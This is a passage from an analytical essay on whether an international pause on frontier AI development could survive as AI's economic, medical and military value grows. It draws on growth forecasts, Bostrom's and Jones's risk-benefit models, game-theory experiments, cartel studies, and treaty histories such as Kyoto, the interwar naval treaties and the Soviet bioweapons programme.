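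Both figures measure the effect of building AI and leave out any productivity gains from using it, so they are a better guide to the shock of a sudden stop than to the benefits people would forgo. In Furman's simulation, if the construction boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after, which is well short of a recession. The macroeconomists in the survey that Econbrowser describes were more worried. They named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next recession, though most did not expect one soon.

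That shock gets larger as the boom continues. If data-centre spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, its effect on output reaches about 0.7% by the end of 2028, excluding any effect from share prices. But some of this activity has displaced other activity, so a pause would release some money and workers for other uses. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

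Evidence on productivity is mixed. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect has been small so far, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the opposing view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment. Furman told 冯 that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov calculated that productivity fell in 2026 after allowing for the equipment and labour firms used.

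Forecasts differ far more than estimates of the past. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for an Anthropic institute, models three paths to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several forecasts from people close to the industry and gives a lower one of its own.

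| Source of the forecast | What it expects |
|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | AI adds less than half a point to annual growth by 2030 |
| Furman, in remarks to 冯 | Productivity growth rises from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | GDP 8% higher by 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years |
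| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Growth of perhaps 10–15% a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Growth of 15% a year by 2030 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI | Growth of 30% a year or more within the decade |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | The economy could double within a year in the 2030s |

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think double-digit economic growth would also require AI to automate most of the economy quickly. People would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, rather than on personal services or scarce land and materials, and someone would have to buy all the extra output. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Even 4.7% a year would double incomes in 15 years.

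Better data may not settle the matter soon. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two prominent forecasts from 2024 that reached very different results from the same formula because their assumptions differed.

### Lives and health

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk people now alive should accept for a technology that might prevent most of those deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. A launch then increases life expectancy as long as the chance of failure, *x*, satisfies

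(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or *x* below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares an immediate launch with never launching, so it says nothing against waiting for a safer one. In Bostrom's model of timing, a share *m*₀ of people die each year before the launch and a much smaller share *m*₁ die each year after it, while safety research cuts the risk of failure at a continuous rate *r*. It is best to launch once that risk has fallen to

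(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The table applies this rule to a few cases.

| Risk of failure today | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is often pointless if safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. The best delay also depends considerably on other assumptions. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay is zero.

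Bostrom's death rate matters even more. An average of 40 years of life left implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.75%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of about three. With the actual rate, the 8-month delay becomes about 11 years. With a rate of 1%, which allows for the ageing of people now alive, it is still nearly 9 years. The health case for haste is much weaker than in the published model, at least for people who do not discount the future heavily.

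In the model, the expected life lost to each year's delay nearly doubles as the risk from launching AI falls from 50% to 10%. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone is worth 700 years of expected life to each person, and a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's delay takes away about 17 of those years. When the risk has fallen to 10%, the same chance of dying takes away about 31 years. The loss can never exceed 35 years, which is 2.5% of the 1,400 years a launch with no risk would be worth, and it does not grow with AI's commercial value.

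Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Giving weight to future generations makes extinction a much greater loss and justifies longer delays. Even counting only people alive today, a short pause is often worthwhile once developers have a system capable of superhuman work but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and would probably make rapid progress on safety. Bostrom also warns that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, because a badly run pause could increase the danger.

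Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in its final form in 2024, weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In the simplest version, a society should go on using a dangerous AI for as long as

δ × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate that AI makes possible, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. For the average American, *v* is about 6. Growth of 10% a year is therefore worth a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%.

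How long people should go on taking that risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Suppose the risk is 1% a year. If the appeal fades slowly (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. If the appeal fades faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones considers the second kind of assumption more plausible, partly because the first would justify almost any gamble for unlimited wealth.

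Under that second assumption, growth justifies less risk as people get richer. If consumption doubled, *v* would rise from 6 to 13, and the yearly risk worth taking for 10% growth would fall from 1.7% to 0.8%. The economic benefits of AI could therefore grow in dollars while shrinking relative to the value people place on survival.

Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single risk at the moment of adoption. With a coefficient of 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. If AI also halved the death rate, growth of 10% would justify a risk of up to 29%. The medical gains forgone during a pause may therefore matter much more than the forgone output.

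### Military power

Military power has no market price, and governments keep much of the evidence about it secret. The public dispute is mostly about whether a lead in AI could be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case that it could. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the best humans at every kind of mental work, so a state that controlled it could automate most labour, greatly speed up research and turn the resulting economic and technological superiority into military superiority.

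Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any state would get far enough ahead to defeat its rivals. They argue that very advanced AI might defeat a rival that had only today's systems, but not one that was a step behind. States that are behind can learn from the leader's published models and steal unpublished ones. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are at level two or three, and only level five would keep out the most capable state hackers. Like Katzke and Futerman, they add that a threatened rival might attack the leader's data centres, and that progress fast enough to open a wide gap would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

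Evidence on particular military uses partly supports these doubts. For weapons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Armies still need factories to build large numbers of drones and other weapons. For cyber operations, they cite a 2022 study by Smeets and note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving leading cyber powers. That evidence predates today's AI agents, and it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In intelligence, better surveillance could make a lead easier to keep by protecting the leader's own projects from sabotage.

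These doubts apply less to a state that secretly breaks a pause. Rivals cannot steal a model or attack a data centre that they don't know about. They have also paused their own work, so the gap widens until they discover the breach. Theft might then help them catch up, unless the leader has already used its advantage.

To show how the doubts change the game, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff to racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. A state whose rival is holding back then has no reason to race. But because the two payoffs are equal, even a small increase in the prize would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reason to think the prize is smaller than enthusiasts believe, but they don't show whether it is growing.

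### What a pause on new models would forgo

A frontier pause stops developers from building more capable systems, while a pause on use would also stop people from using existing systems. Most estimates of AI's value combine the gains from existing and future systems, so they overstate what a frontier pause would forgo, especially in its early years.

Much of the value of existing systems is still to come. Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman told 冯 that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to gain substantially from AI, and that the economy uses only a small fraction of what existing models can do. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* survey in which 54% of 94 economists expected AI to bring large gains to many or nearly all G20 economies over the next decade. Most of those countries do not build frontier models,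 so their gains would have to come mainly from adoption.

Electricity spread in a similar way. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) describes factories designed around one large engine that drove the machines by belts. Owners had to redesign these factories before they could get the full benefit of electric motors.

Slow adoption would delay the cost of waiting, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that without a pause, developers would release a new generation of models every year, and each would eventually raise national output by 2%. The table shows the output forgone in a given year of a pause, assuming the gains from each generation arrive evenly over the time it takes to spread.

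| Year of the pause | Each generation takes ten years to spread | Each takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 5 | 2% | 7% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

If adoption is slow, the first three years account for only about 2% of the output forgone over ten. So the premise that waiting forgoes more value each year is probably right for national output, but the increase starts from a very low level. A ten-year pause could forgo a great deal of output even though a two-year pause would forgo little.

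Some benefits do not depend on millions of firms changing how they work. In 2026, an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and mathematicians could use the result at once. A pause would delay such discoveries from its first day. Medicine falls in between, because researchers might find a drug quickly but would still need years of clinical trials.

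The timing of lost lives also depends on when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If it was ten years away, delaying it with a three-year pause today would lead to no extra deaths until the eleventh year. Existing AI could also reduce the eventual loss by advancing medicine. Bostrom points out that if medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they now face in ten.

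Investors, by contrast, could lose money as soon as governments announced a pause. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their share prices depend on profits that investors expect years from now. The companies would save some of what they now spend on training new models, but their shares would probably still fall. The financial cost of a pause could therefore peak at the start, when society had forgone almost nothing else.

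The forgone value also depends on what a pause bans. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. A pause might also ban research into such algorithms, because the research could help a secret programme. That would keep existing AI more expensive than it would otherwise be and slow its spread. Limits on chips or data centres could do the same.

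### Whose gains count

The people who decide whether to keep an agreement may gain much more from AI than other citizens. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) compares that figure, for 2030, with $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% in the extreme scenario. If it stays near 60% in the modest one, workers as a group earn about $20 trillion either way, and the owners of capital receive all of the extra $10 trillion. Unless governments redistributed some of that money, a pause that prevented the extreme scenario would greatly reduce investors' income without lowering workers' average wages.

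People also differ in how much risk they should accept. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of 4% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, since they have less to lose or are less likely to live to see a later one. If the people in charge are always healthy and comfortable, they might keep postponing the launch long after it would benefit most others.

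Self-interest can also favour haste. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. A leader who cares mainly about the next few decades does not count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

Governments and companies act on the value they expect from AI, which may be far from the true value. Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year during a pause. Someone who believes new AI would raise growth to 15% expects the economy to be 82% larger after five years without the pause than with it. Someone who expects 4.5% growth puts the difference at 13%. The first person would be much more tempted to abandon an agreement to pause, even if the second turned out to be right.

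AI insiders may be especially prone to overestimate the technology's economic value. Moll and Imas suggest that insiders see how quickly their own work is changing and assume the rest of the economy will change as fast. Motivated reasoning may add to the error, since many insiders would profit from the growth they predict. But insiders also see new capabilities before anyone else, so outsiders could be underestimating the technology's value.

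Believing that AI has great military value can also start a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a full race to AGI, partly because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. They warned that a state that started racing could convince its rival that AGI would give a decisive advantage, whether or not that was true. An agreement could then fail because each government thought the other saw more value in AI, even if neither had found a new use for it.

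## What laboratory games, cartels and past treaties show

Governments have never had to keep a long agreement to hold back AI, so evidence about how parties behave as the temptation to break an agreement grows must come from other settings. In laboratory games, researchers can change one payoff at a time, but the players are usually students competing for small sums. Firms in cartels and governments in treaties have far more to lose, but when their temptation grows, other things usually change too.

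### A pot that grows with every turn

In the centipede game, the reward for ending cooperation grows each time the players continue it. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, started two players with pots of 40 cents and 10 cents. The first player can take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pot to the other player, or pass, which doubles both pots and gives the second player the same choice. In the short version, each player has two turns, and if both players always pass, the first gets $6.40 and the second $1.60.

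Both players do better if they let the pots grow for a while. But on the last turn, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and only $1.60 by passing, so the first player should take one turn earlier. The same reasoning, which also undermines an agreement with a known date of failure, applies to each earlier turn, so the first player should take at once, for 40 cents.

Students rarely played this way. Only one of the 138 took the money at every opportunity, and nine passed even on the last turn, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in *Engineering & Science*, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Each student played nine or ten games, always against a new opponent. The table shows the percentage of games that ended at each turn.

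| Game ended on | Four turns | Four turns, payoffs four times as large | Six turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 7% | 15% | 1% |
| Turn 2 | 36% | 37% | 6% |
| Turn 3 | 37% | 32% | 20% |
| Turn 4 | 15% | 11% | 38% |
| Turn 5 | – | – | 25% |
| Turn 6 | – | – | 8% |
| Nobody took | 5% | 5% | 1% |

In the ordinary four-turn game, 38% of the players who reached the second turn took the money, rising to 65% on the third turn and 75% on the last. Taking became more common even though the temptation, relative to the pot, was the same on each of the first three turns. Compared with taking, passing halved a player's payoff if the opponent took next, and quadrupled it if the opponent passed and the player then got the larger pot. Passing therefore earned more on average if the opponent had more than a one-in-seven chance of passing. Opponents actually passed 62% of the time after the first turn, 35%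 after the second and 25% after the third. On the third turn, passing would have earned an average of about $2.18, compared with $1.60 for taking, yet most players took. They may have disliked the risk or overestimated it.

With quadrupled payoffs, 15% of games ended immediately, compared with 7% of ordinary games, figures also reported by EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics. But only Caltech students played for the higher payoffs, and they were quick to take the money even in the ordinary game. By the second turn, 49% of their ordinary games had ended, compared with 52% of their higher-payoff games. Cox and James's *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found a clearer effect. Players took the money earlier than in 1992, and earlier still when the stakes were higher.

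Practice also made players take sooner. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, reanalysed the 281 ordinary four-turn games and found that each game ended on average about 0.07 turns earlier than the one before, or a little over half a turn earlier by the tenth game.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained the early passing by assuming that a few players were altruists. A selfish player who might be facing an altruist has reason to pass for a while and take a larger pot later. A second set of experiments, described in Engineering & Science, cast doubt on this explanation. The two pots started equal and their total stayed fixed, so passing only made the division less equal. Even an altruist should have stopped at once, but more than half of the games continued past the first turn. The researchers then turned to a model in which players make mistakes and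 allow for the mistakes of others. Some of the passing in the original game may therefore have been error, which makes it weaker evidence that players were willing to cooperate.

*The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a growing pot from that of an approaching bad ending. Participants played a six-turn game in which the pot grew by the same amount each turn. If nobody had taken by the end, both players got nothing in one version (164 participants) and split the final pot equally in the other (162 participants). Selfish and fully rational players would take on the first turn in either version.

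When players got nothing for reaching the end, the chance that a player would take rose by about 12 percentage points per turn. When the game ended in an equal split, that chance stayed near 20%, although the pot grew just as fast. Games with an equal split were also about 24 percentage points more likely to reach the end. Players may therefore resist a growing temptation if they expect a shared reward. For an AI pause, that reward might be a joint return to development once safety research has made it safe.

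Players in the centipede game can't retaliate, because taking ends the game. The game is therefore more like a breach that brings a decisive advantage than one that rivals can answer. Players also receive nothing while they wait, whereas states that pause can keep using the AI they already have.

### Temptation, patience and the fear of being left behind

The best laboratory evidence on breaches that rivals can respond to comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the experimenter ends the game with a known probability, so a 90% chance of another round acts like a discount factor of 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices.

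They reduce the payoffs to two ratios. In the notation used earlier for repeated agreements, where *c* is the payoff while everyone complies, *d* the payoff to cheating and *p* the payoff after a collapse, the first ratio is

*g* = (*d* − *c*) / (*c* − *p*).

The first ratio is the breakout prize divided by the yearly advantage of mutual restraint over collapse. The second, ℓ, is what a player loses by cooperating while the other cheats, divided by the same advantage. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes neither ratio. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested whether such scaling changes behaviour and found no significant effect, so the cartel theorists' result that the size of the payoffs alone does not matter seems to hold for people too.

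The table uses their estimates to calculate how many players would cooperate in the first round of a game, with ℓ at 0.5.

| Temptation (*g*) | Discount factor needed in theory | First game, discount factor 0.5 | First game, 0.9 | Fifteenth game, 0.5 | Fifteenth game, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 55% | 62% | 50% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% | 58% | 43% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 43% | 50% | 28% | 62% |

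Cooperation falls gradually as temptation rises. In theory, players with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain cooperation until *g* reached 9, but in practice many defect long before that. A growing breakout prize can therefore damage an agreement well before cheating becomes the better choice in theory.

The theoretical threshold leaves out ℓ, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate has no reason to fear being exploited. Players in experiments are not certain, and they cooperate less when ℓ is high. A stricter condition allows for this doubt. Suppose that a player thinks the other is equally likely to defect from the start or to cooperate until betrayed. Cooperating is then the better choice if

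δ ≥ (*g* + ℓ) / (1 + *g* + ℓ).

When *g* and ℓ are both 1, the discount factor must be at least 0.67, compared with 0.5 under the usual condition. If ℓ rises to 4, it must be at least 0.83, even though *g*, the temptation to cheat, is unchanged. In the seventh game that participants played, 56% cooperated when the stricter condition held and 16% when it did not.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. In two experiments with a discount factor of 0.875, 86% of players cooperated when *g* and ℓ were both 1/3, but only about a third did when *g* was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5. AI's growing military value could also reduce cooperation by putting a state at a greater disadvantage if it alone kept its word. Two governments that did not want to cheat might then abandon restraint because neither trusted the other enough.

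Experience affects cooperation almost as much as the payoffs do. When the chance of another round rises from about 10% to 90%, cooperation in players' first game rises only from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the same change raises cooperation from 20% to 81%, because players have learned when cooperation lasts. States would enter an AI agreement with experience of arms control but none of restraining AI, and they could not practise first. The first-game figures may therefore be the better guide, so the threat of losing future cooperation may deter cheating less than theory implies.

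All these experiments kept the payoffs fixed within each game. They compared groups that faced different temptations, but did not test how one group behaves as its temptation grows.

### Stakes as large as a year's salary

The British television show *Golden Balls* offered much larger sums. At the end of each episode, two contestants each secretly chose whether to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 contestants in 287 episodes. The jackpots ranged from less than £3 to £100,150 and averaged £13,416. About a fifth of contestants played for more than the median British annual salary.

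Overall, 53% of contestants chose to split. The rate was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and about 45% for larger ones. But above £1,500 the size of the jackpot made no clear difference, even when it reached tens of thousands of pounds.

Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants judged the jackpot by comparison. Five hundred pounds would be a large sum in a laboratory but was a disappointment on this show, so contestants may have felt they might as well be generous with it. In the early episodes, for the same actual jackpot, doubling the largest jackpot that had been possible raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* reports a similar pattern among students and residents of Tokyo who played prisoner's dilemmas for several different amounts. They cooperated more at the lower amounts, whatever the absolute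 sums. If governments think like this, they may tolerate a loss that looks small beside AI's future promise but resent the same loss if they compare it with last year's.

The show made cooperation easier than a true prisoner's dilemma would. A contestant who expected the other to steal would get nothing either way, so they lost no money by splitting and looked good on television. A state that held back while its rival advanced could lose a great deal. On the other hand, contestants had no future dealings to protect, and nearly half still cooperated when large sums were at stake.

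An opponent's earlier hostility affected contestants' choices more than the money at stake did. Contestants were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose to split the money with an opponent who had voted to remove them from the show, though only 28 people were in that position.

### A railway cartel and petrol stations

Economists have tested theories of collusion on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the east coast. It operated openly in the 1880s, before the United States banned such agreements, so it left unusually good records. Using weekly data from 1880 to 1886, Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, found that the railways had switched between collusion and price wars, and that prices were about two-thirds higher during collusion than during price wars.

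Rotemberg and Saloner expected collusion to be hardest to sustain in booms. Porter and Edward Green explained price wars differently. In their theory, firms cannot see their rivals' actual prices. When a firm's sales fall, it cannot tell whether demand has dropped or a rival has secretly cut its price. Firms therefore start a price war whenever sales fall far enough, even if nobody has cheated, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. Later they return to collusion.

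*Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) compared the two theories using the railway data and found some support for Green and Porter's. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) accounted for shocks to the grain market and the price of other transport, and found that unexpected shocks, not the regular cycle of demand, set off the periods of instability.

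That regular cycle came from ships on the Great Lakes, which took business from the railways every year when the ice melted. *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, by Lobato and Walsh, presents a simplified model in which railways that foresee a large and lasting fall in demand cannot sustain the highest collusive price, even before demand falls. This is the effect Haltiwanger and Harrington describe, in which firms cheat because they have less future profit to lose.

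Petrol retailing also provides evidence on expected future profits. In *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Borenstein and Shepard (1996) studied 43 American cities over 72 months. For a given level of current demand, retailers charged higher margins when they could expect demand to rise the next month. In their 1993 working paper of the same title, which covered 59 cities, a 10% rise in expected demand was associated with margins about 3.7% higher. Margins fell by about as much when retailers could expect the wholesale price to rise by 10%, since that would reduce their future profits.

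The petrol data support the prediction, made in both Rotemberg and Saloner's model and Haltiwanger and Harrington's, that firms are less likely to cheat now when future cooperation is more valuable. They also count against the idea that a growing market must undermine collusion. But they cannot show that any retailers had agreed to keep prices up, and a month is short compared with a pause on AI.

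Neither market closely resembles a pause, in which a cheat could gain growth that the others give up. The railways may offer a more useful warning, because parties to an AI agreement would also have an incomplete view of what the others were doing. If one country suddenly released a much better model, its rivals might not know whether it had broken the limits or found a cleverer method within them. An agreement could collapse over such a misunderstanding even if the temptation to cheat had not grown. The railways could end a price war and start colluding again, but states might find it much harder to restore an AI agreement after a year of racing, because they would keep what they had learned.

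### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The rising value of oil may have led Canada to leave the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Canada had promised to cut its average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. Between 2002, when it ratified the treaty, and 2011, output from the Alberta oil sands more than doubled, to about 1.6 million barrels a day, and the price of oil more than tripled. In December 2011, the government announced that Canada would withdraw.

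But the oil sands produced only about 7% of Canada's emissions in 2010. Total emissions that year were about 17% above the 1990 level, and would have been about 9% above it even without the oil sands. Neither the Liberals, who ratified the treaty, nor the Conservatives, who had opposed it and took office in 2006, adopted many policies strong enough to meet Canada's target. The United States had never ratified the protocol, and China had no binding target.

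The timing suggests that the cost of making up for past failures also mattered. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would cost about C$14 billion, largely because Canada would have to buy emission credits from abroad. Withdrawal took effect in December 2012, just before the period for meeting the target ended. A party that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, and Canada avoided this by leaving.

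The growing value of oil probably made Canada's government less willing to act. But the case is better evidence that a rising waiting cost can weaken an agreement than that a rising breakout prize can, because Canada gained no lead over countries that kept their promises. It could sell its oil whether or not they cut their emissions, and it had little to fear from their response.

### Japan and the naval treaties

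Japan's exit from the naval treaties resembles competition over AI more closely, because it concerned military power. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan's leaders accepted this partly because they knew American industry could outbuild them in an unrestricted race. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement.

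Naval power had become more valuable to Japan's leaders. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, a war with the United States or Britain seemed more likely, and a larger fleet would help Japan expand in Asia. Naval planners also hoped for a temporary lead. They designed the *Yamato* class battleships at about 64,000 tons, well over the treaty limit of 35,000, and expected the United States to hesitate to build ships too wide for the Panama Canal.

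The people making the decision had changed too. Many naval officers had seen Japan's lower ratio as a humiliation from the beginning. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi in 1930, during the dispute over the London treaty, and naval officers murdered a later prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai, in 1932. The navy minister then forced leading supporters of the treaties into retirement. Greater military value gave the remaining officers a reason to leave the treaties, but Japan acted on it because they had defeated their opponents at home.

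Withdrawal gave Japan only a brief advantage. The United States expanded its own shipbuilding, and in 1940 Congress approved expanding the fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners calculated that their navy would have about 70% of American strength in late 1941 but only about 30% by 1944. This forecast contributed to the decision to attack in 1941, while Japan still had a chance. The decision is an example of Powell's commitment problem, in which a state fights because it expects to grow weaker. Japan's withdrawal also shows that a government may break out of a treaty even when its rival can respond, if it overvalues a temporary lead or expects to use that lead quickly.

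### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly violated it. The treaty banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. By 1974, before the treaty came into force, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that hid a weapons programme. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

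New methods of altering genes appeared in the early 1970s, and Soviet scientists persuaded the leadership that these could produce better weapons. The Soviet arsenal included smallpox, and it became even more valuable after the world eradicated the disease and countries stopped vaccinating, which left their populations more vulnerable. By ending vaccination, other countries increased the breakout prize, and pessimists expect the conduct of others to have the same effect with AI.

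Yet rising value cannot explain why the Soviet Union decided to cheat, because the country never began to comply with the treaty. Secrecy and mistrust explain more of the decision. Without inspections, the government had little reason to fear discovery, and many Soviet officials believed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Soviet military and scientific institutions also had money and careers to protect.

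The danger of the weapons did not deter Soviet leaders either. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme, so it evidently accepted a small risk to its own citizens. An AI system that threatened the leaders themselves might deter them more, but only if they believed the danger was real.

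### Which agreements governments sign

These three cases cannot show how often rising value destroys treaties, because all three are well known for their failures. A survey of every treaty would not settle the question either. Governments choose what to sign, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom pointed out, and they sign most readily when restraint requires them to give up little. Even the Montreal Protocol, the successful treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, benefited from the arrival of affordable substitutes.

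A simple example shows how misleading this selection can be. Suppose governments could sign 100 agreements. In 50 of them, restraint means giving up little, and each has a 2% chance of collapsing every year. In the other 50, restraint means giving up a lot, and each has a 20% chance. Governments sign 45 of the first kind and five of the second. About 75% of the signed agreements will last ten years, and a historian might give an AI agreement the same chance. But if restraint in AI means giving up a lot, the chance is about 11%.

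Even that reading of the record may be too optimistic. Governments that sign a demanding agreement probably trust one another more than usual, or fear the alternative more, so the few such agreements on record may last longer than a typical one would. But the same would apply to an AI agreement, because if two rival governments signed a demanding pause, that would itself be a sign of unusual fear or trust.

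Laboratory games avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs and players cannot decline a difficult game. The laboratory evidence on temptation is therefore more convincing than the treaty record, even though the games involve small sums of money.

### Two states and a decisive technology

Both the experiments and the petrol data indicate that larger stakes need not destroy cooperation if the gains from cooperating also grow. The evidence is also fairly consistent that mistrust itself undermines cooperation. Players defect more when they stand to lose more by cooperating alone, railways started price wars that they could not trace to a cheat, and Soviet officials doubted that their rival had disarmed.

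In Canada and Japan, opponents of the treaty took control of the government or the navy before the country withdrew, a kind of change that experiments on individuals don't capture. An AI agreement could also fail because its opponents came to power, and AI's growing value would matter partly by winning them more support. Because leadership can change at any time, restraint need not decline steadily, as the pessimistic argument says it will.

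An AI agreement between only two leading states would have some advantages over a large treaty. Each state would know that its own breach would probably end the agreement, and neither could hope that a third party would restrain the other. Canada, by contrast, could leave the Kyoto Protocol without expecting everyone else to follow.

A decisive advantage would remove much of this protection. In both the centipede game and *Golden Balls*, a player can commit a breach that the other side can never respond to. Somebody took the money in 95% of the ordinary four-turn centipede games and 99% of the six-turn ones. In *Golden Balls*, van den Assem and colleagues found that at least one contestant stole in 69% of episodes. These results are the strongest experimental support for the pessimists. But players in the centipede game often cooperated for several turns, and a breach in either game did not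 endanger the player who committed it, whereas racing to build uncontrollable AI might endanger whoever does it.

Breaking a naval treaty had limited value because battleships took years to build and everyone could see the shipyards. Biological weapons were easier to hide. A defector gave Western governments their first detailed account of the Soviet programme in 1989, about fifteen years after it began. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the leading country never has more than twelve months to discover a secret programme and respond.

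## What AI developers and governments have done under rising stakes

No government has signed a binding agreement to slow AI, and no developer has signed one with a rival. The record since 2023 consists of requests, voluntary pledges and revisions to those pledges. It shows how reluctant companies and governments are to commit, and how companies treat promises they can change on their own. It cannot show how often parties would cheat on a treaty to slow AI, because none has been signed.

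### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not agree. No leading developer paused training.

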